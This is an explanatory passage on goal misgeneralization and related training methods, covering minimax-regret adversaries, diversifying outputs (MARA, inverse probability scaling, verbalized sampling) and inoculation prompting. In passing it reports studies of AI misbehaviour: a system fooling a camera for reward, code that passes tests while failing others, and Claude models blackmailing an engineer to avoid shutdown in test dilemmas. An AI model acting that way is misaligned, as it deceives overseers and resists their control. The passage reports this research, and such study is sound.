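A program can search for distinguishing situations during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) use an adversary, a second program that tends to choose training levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns there. An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has no regret when the cheese is there, but it misses the reward when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy goal to do this.

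The theory sorts levels by how badly an agent that pursues the proxy goal can do on the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns more than C below the maximum for the true goal. Because this requires only one such policy, a particular agent can still do well in a distinguishing level by luck. For example, if two equally short paths lead to the corner and one passes the cheese, a corner-seeking agent may pick up the cheese on its way.

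Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes but in 90% of mazes after deployment. An agent that always goes to the corner, and never passes the cheese by accident, averages 0.99 in training and 0.10 after deployment. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it can produce this agent. Theorem 1 generalizes the example. If the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal after deployment. Whether training finds that policy depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

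A different objective, minimax expected regret, minimizes the highest average regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the mix of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle be best in every level, so the lowest possible value is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that value has an average regret of at most 0.02 in every possible mix, including the mix after deployment. This guarantee is Theorem 2, and it holds for any proxy goal. It is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, because even the best policy then has some regret.

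Searching for mazes with low reward would work less well than searching for mazes with high regret. If walls completely block off the cheese, every agent earns 0, so an adversary looking for low reward could keep choosing such mazes without teaching the agent anything. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, in which a mouse looked for cheese usually in a corner, looked for cheese usually on a dish, or collected keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the true goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most flexible adversary, which also made random edits to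 levels, succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero when it was given the best possible reward in each level. It could succeed even when none of the original levels were distinguishing, if its edits could create some that were.

Calculating the best possible reward required a program that solved each maze exactly, which designers of more realistic systems will rarely have. They can instead use the highest reward the agent has earned in a level as an estimate of the best possible one. In the key task, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent opens one and has never opened more. Its true regret is two chests, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary passes over a level the agent could learn from.

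The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish between the behaviors. A program that checks whether a mouse has reached the cheese meets this assumption, but in the vault example, people approve of a plan that fools the camera. An honest system would then have high regret in the situations where deception earns more reward, and the adversary would train it on more of them. Searching harder for situations that distinguish between the behaviors would make this problem worse.

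### Keeping several candidate goals and asking a person

Another approach is to train several models that fit the data but disagree on other inputs, then let a person choose among them. Retraining with new random seeds may not produce this disagreement, since all the networks in the experiments that paired digits with photographs relied on the digits. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that force models to differ. Teney and colleagues train a collection of models and penalize those whose predictions respond to the same changes in the input. DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one model with several outputs and penalizes how much their predictions on unlabeled data reveal about one another (their mutual information).

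Suppose two outputs each sort images into two equally common classes. If they always agree, the first prediction determines the second, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they always disagree, so reversing one output's answers does not lower the penalty. If one output uses the digit and the other uses the photograph, and the unlabeled images pair digits with photographs at random, the mutual information is zero. A person can then label an image on which the two outputs disagree and keep the output that matches the label.

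Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to the coin game with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary algorithm for extending what an agent has learned to new environments. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward information, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. From these recordings and the original training data, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. The table gives the results on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

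| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that moved right at random, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The final agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how many misses came from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. They claim in their title that the method solves goal misgeneralization, but their evidence comes from a single game.

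The agent that maximized the average of both rewards needed no answer from a human. Averaging works well in the coin game because an agent can often collect the coin and then run to the right end. If it had time for only one, it would earn an average of 0.5 either way, and the two behaviors would be tied again.

Designers can sometimes settle the choice by asking a person a few questions. If each yes-or-no answer rules out half the candidates, one answer is enough for two candidates and ten are enough for about a thousand. This works only if the intended goal is among the candidates and the person can tell them apart. In the vault example, a person who watches only the camera could not choose between the direct translator and the human simulator on the cases where they differ.

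Sometimes designers cannot reach any distinguishing situations before deployment. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that try to detect unfamiliar situations and can then ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 1 for a wrong action, asking is better when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. An agent with the wrong goal may badly underestimate that chance. The critic's estimates in the coin game hardly changed in response to a coin, so an agent that relied on them to decide when to ask would probably run past the coin without asking.

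### Rewards that keep every good answer

When people want variety, designers can try to keep all the tied answers instead of choosing one. This makes sense for jokes or candidate drug molecules. It would be a mistake in the coin game because it would preserve the unwanted goal along with the intended one.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the best policy under a KL penalty makes all good answers equally likely. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The designer sets a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch, the training program finds the good answer z that the reference policy π₀ makes most likely, and it replaces the reward of every good answer y with

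R(z) + beta × ln[π₀(z)/π₀(y)].

A good answer that the reference policy rarely gives earns a bonus, while answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the formula for the best policy, the bonus is divided by beta and exactly cancels the reference policy's preference for z, so y and z end up with the same probability.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, correct the learning process instead. To offset the advantage that plain gradient steps give to common answers, their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If outcome i has reward rᵢ and probability pᵢ, its score zᵢ then changes at the rate

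dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards).

The change is zero when pᵢ equals rᵢ divided by the sum of all rewards, so each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. The table shows the results of both methods on Dymetman's example with five outputs, where valid outputs get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 (invalid) | Output 5 (invalid) |
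|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward under MARA, beta = 0.1 | 1.079 | 1 | 1.020 | 0 | 0 |
| First change in score, plain gradient | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| First change in score, inverse scaling | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.46 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Under the plain gradient, the probability of output 2 rises fastest because it was the most likely at the start. Inverse scaling makes the probability of output 1, the rarest valid output, rise fastest. Inverse scaling and MARA both aim for a policy that produces each valid output about a third of the time. MARA adds only small bonuses to the rewards, 0.079 for output 1 and 0.020 for output 3.

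MARA starts every answer above the threshold from the same reward. With a threshold of 1.9, two jokes that a reward model scores at 2.03 and 1.93 tie again, but a joke that scores 5 ties with them too. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which differences in quality count. Inverse scaling keeps the differences in reward but can give too much weight to a large number of poor answers. If one answer earns 1 and 1,000 others earn 0.01 each, the poor answers together receive about 91% of the probability. Inverse scaling is better suited to tasks where wrong answers earn exactly zero.

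GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training a language model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. All but one of the runs with ordinary rewards settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. Many of the MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat, MARA raised scores from a reward model not used in training, and the answers used more varied phrases, but their meanings were no more varied than with ordinary training. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 on one task), but a measure of how many structurally different groups they covered fell from 67 to 59.

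Sinha and colleagues report larger gains on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions. They compared their method with GRPO and with FlowRL, which also aims to make probabilities proportional to rewards. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
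| Rebuilding 3D structures from a top view | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Finding logical rules that fit observations | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of settings. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, so inverse scaling beat GRPO on this task with every combination, but sometimes only barely. The settings matter because the training program estimates each outcome's probability from a small group of samples. With four samples, any outcome that appears has an estimated probability of at least 25%, however rare it is. With many samples, a rare outcome can receive such a large reward that it destabilizes training, so Sinha and colleagues set a minimum for the estimated probability.

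Outcomes are also hard to count in ordinary writing. If all eight answers in a batch are worded differently, each has an estimated frequency of one-eighth, and scaling multiplies all their rewards by the same number. Designers first have to group answers they regard as the same, and that grouping determines which kinds of variety remain. In a grid experiment with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, GRPO ended up going almost exclusively to the first. Inverse scaling kept both destinations but narrowed the policy to a few paths to each.

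When outcomes have exactly equal rewards, whether maximizing expected reward leads to collapse depends on the optimization algorithm. The natural gradient, for example, keeps the ratios between equally rewarded outcomes constant. Sinha and colleagues claim that collapse occurs whatever the algorithm, but their theorem covers only plain gradient steps on a softmax policy.

A designer may want variety for some requests and a single dependable answer for others. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play several numbered roles ("role 1", "role 2") and rewards each response for differing in meaning from the other roles' responses. A response earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed text. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained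 model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. Without the role instruction, the trained model gives ordinary single answers.

### Asking for a list

Users can also get more variety from a model without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues, who traced repetitive output to raters' taste for typical text, propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five coffee jokes and their probabilities. The model might give joke A a probability of 0.35 and joke B 0.25. A program then draws a joke at random according to these probabilities, which helps because language models are poor at making random choices. Zhang and colleagues report that creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with this method as with direct requests, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

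The probabilities may contribute little to this gain. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking a model to list every answer it could think of. They measured coverage, the total quality of the distinct answers as a percentage of the best possible total. The table shows coverage after 50 answers. For the open-ended questions, 100% would require 200 distinct answers of the highest quality, so 50 answers could reach at most 25%.

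| Questions | Model | List all answers | List all answers with probabilities | Original verbalized sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixed set of answers | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended | Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

Asking for probabilities helped in only one of the four comparisons, and only slightly. This doesn't contradict the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found over direct requests, since both methods compared here ask for several answers at once. That lets a model avoid repeating its earlier answers, which it can't see when each request is separate.

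Longer lists lower the quality of individual answers. When Liu and colleagues picked one of 18 models at random for each question and asked for one answer at a time, they got an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers at once raised the number of distinct answers to 27.8 but lowered the mean quality to 3.7. Answers also got worse toward the end of a list.

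Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that asking instruction-trained models for several stories in the same conversation increased the variety of characters, places and genres, but not to the level of the pretrained models. They therefore propose protecting variety during training. In pretraining, each document comes with a short description of its topic and other features, and the model learns to write the description before the document. In later training, the model learns how to respond given a description, but the loss leaves out the descriptions, so the model should keep choosing topics much as it did after pretraining. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the instruction-trained and pretrained models. Its main drawback is that developers must add the descriptions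 during pretraining, so they cannot simply apply it to a finished model.

### Changing what the training data teach

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by adding good examples on other subjects. They can also keep the same answers but change the requests, so that the answers no longer suggest a bad character.

Two papers from 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, develop this idea. Tan and colleagues add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" wrote in capitals but still answered in English without it. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues trained on code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, and asked for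 that kind of code in the training requests.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The earlier two-weight model of bad advice shows how this could happen. Without an instruction, training had to add 2 units of bad medical advice, and 1.8 units carried over to other subjects. Suppose an instruction to give bad advice makes the untrained model produce 1.8 of the 2 units. Training then has to add only 0.2 units, and the weights end at g = 0.06 and m = 0.02. When the instruction is removed after training, the model gives 0.18 units of bad advice on other subjects. If the instruction produced only 1 unit before training, 0.9 units would carry over. This fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues that the more strongly an instruction produces the behavior before training, the better it prevents the behavior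 afterward.

Developers have to know which trait to name, and the model may still show that trait when a later request resembles the training instruction. Changing the stated purpose of a request doesn't always work either. Saying that the request was for teaching worked for Betley and colleagues but failed for Nadaf.

Teaching good behavior can create ties too. Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A model trained to refuse in many similar stories might learn that blackmail is wrong, or only that it should refuse in such stories. Both rules would earn the same score on the test.

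In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a model had learned the narrower lesson. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on artificial dilemmas similar to the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training data. These models may differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments on older Claude models. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero and improved its results on a broader automated assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems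 that behave well.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice examples worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to situations that look nothing like the test, so it can favor the broader rule in a way that a bare refusal does not. The form of the data may also have mattered, because a person, not the model, faced the dilemma in these examples. A rule about refusing in one kind of story would not have been enough to produce good answers.
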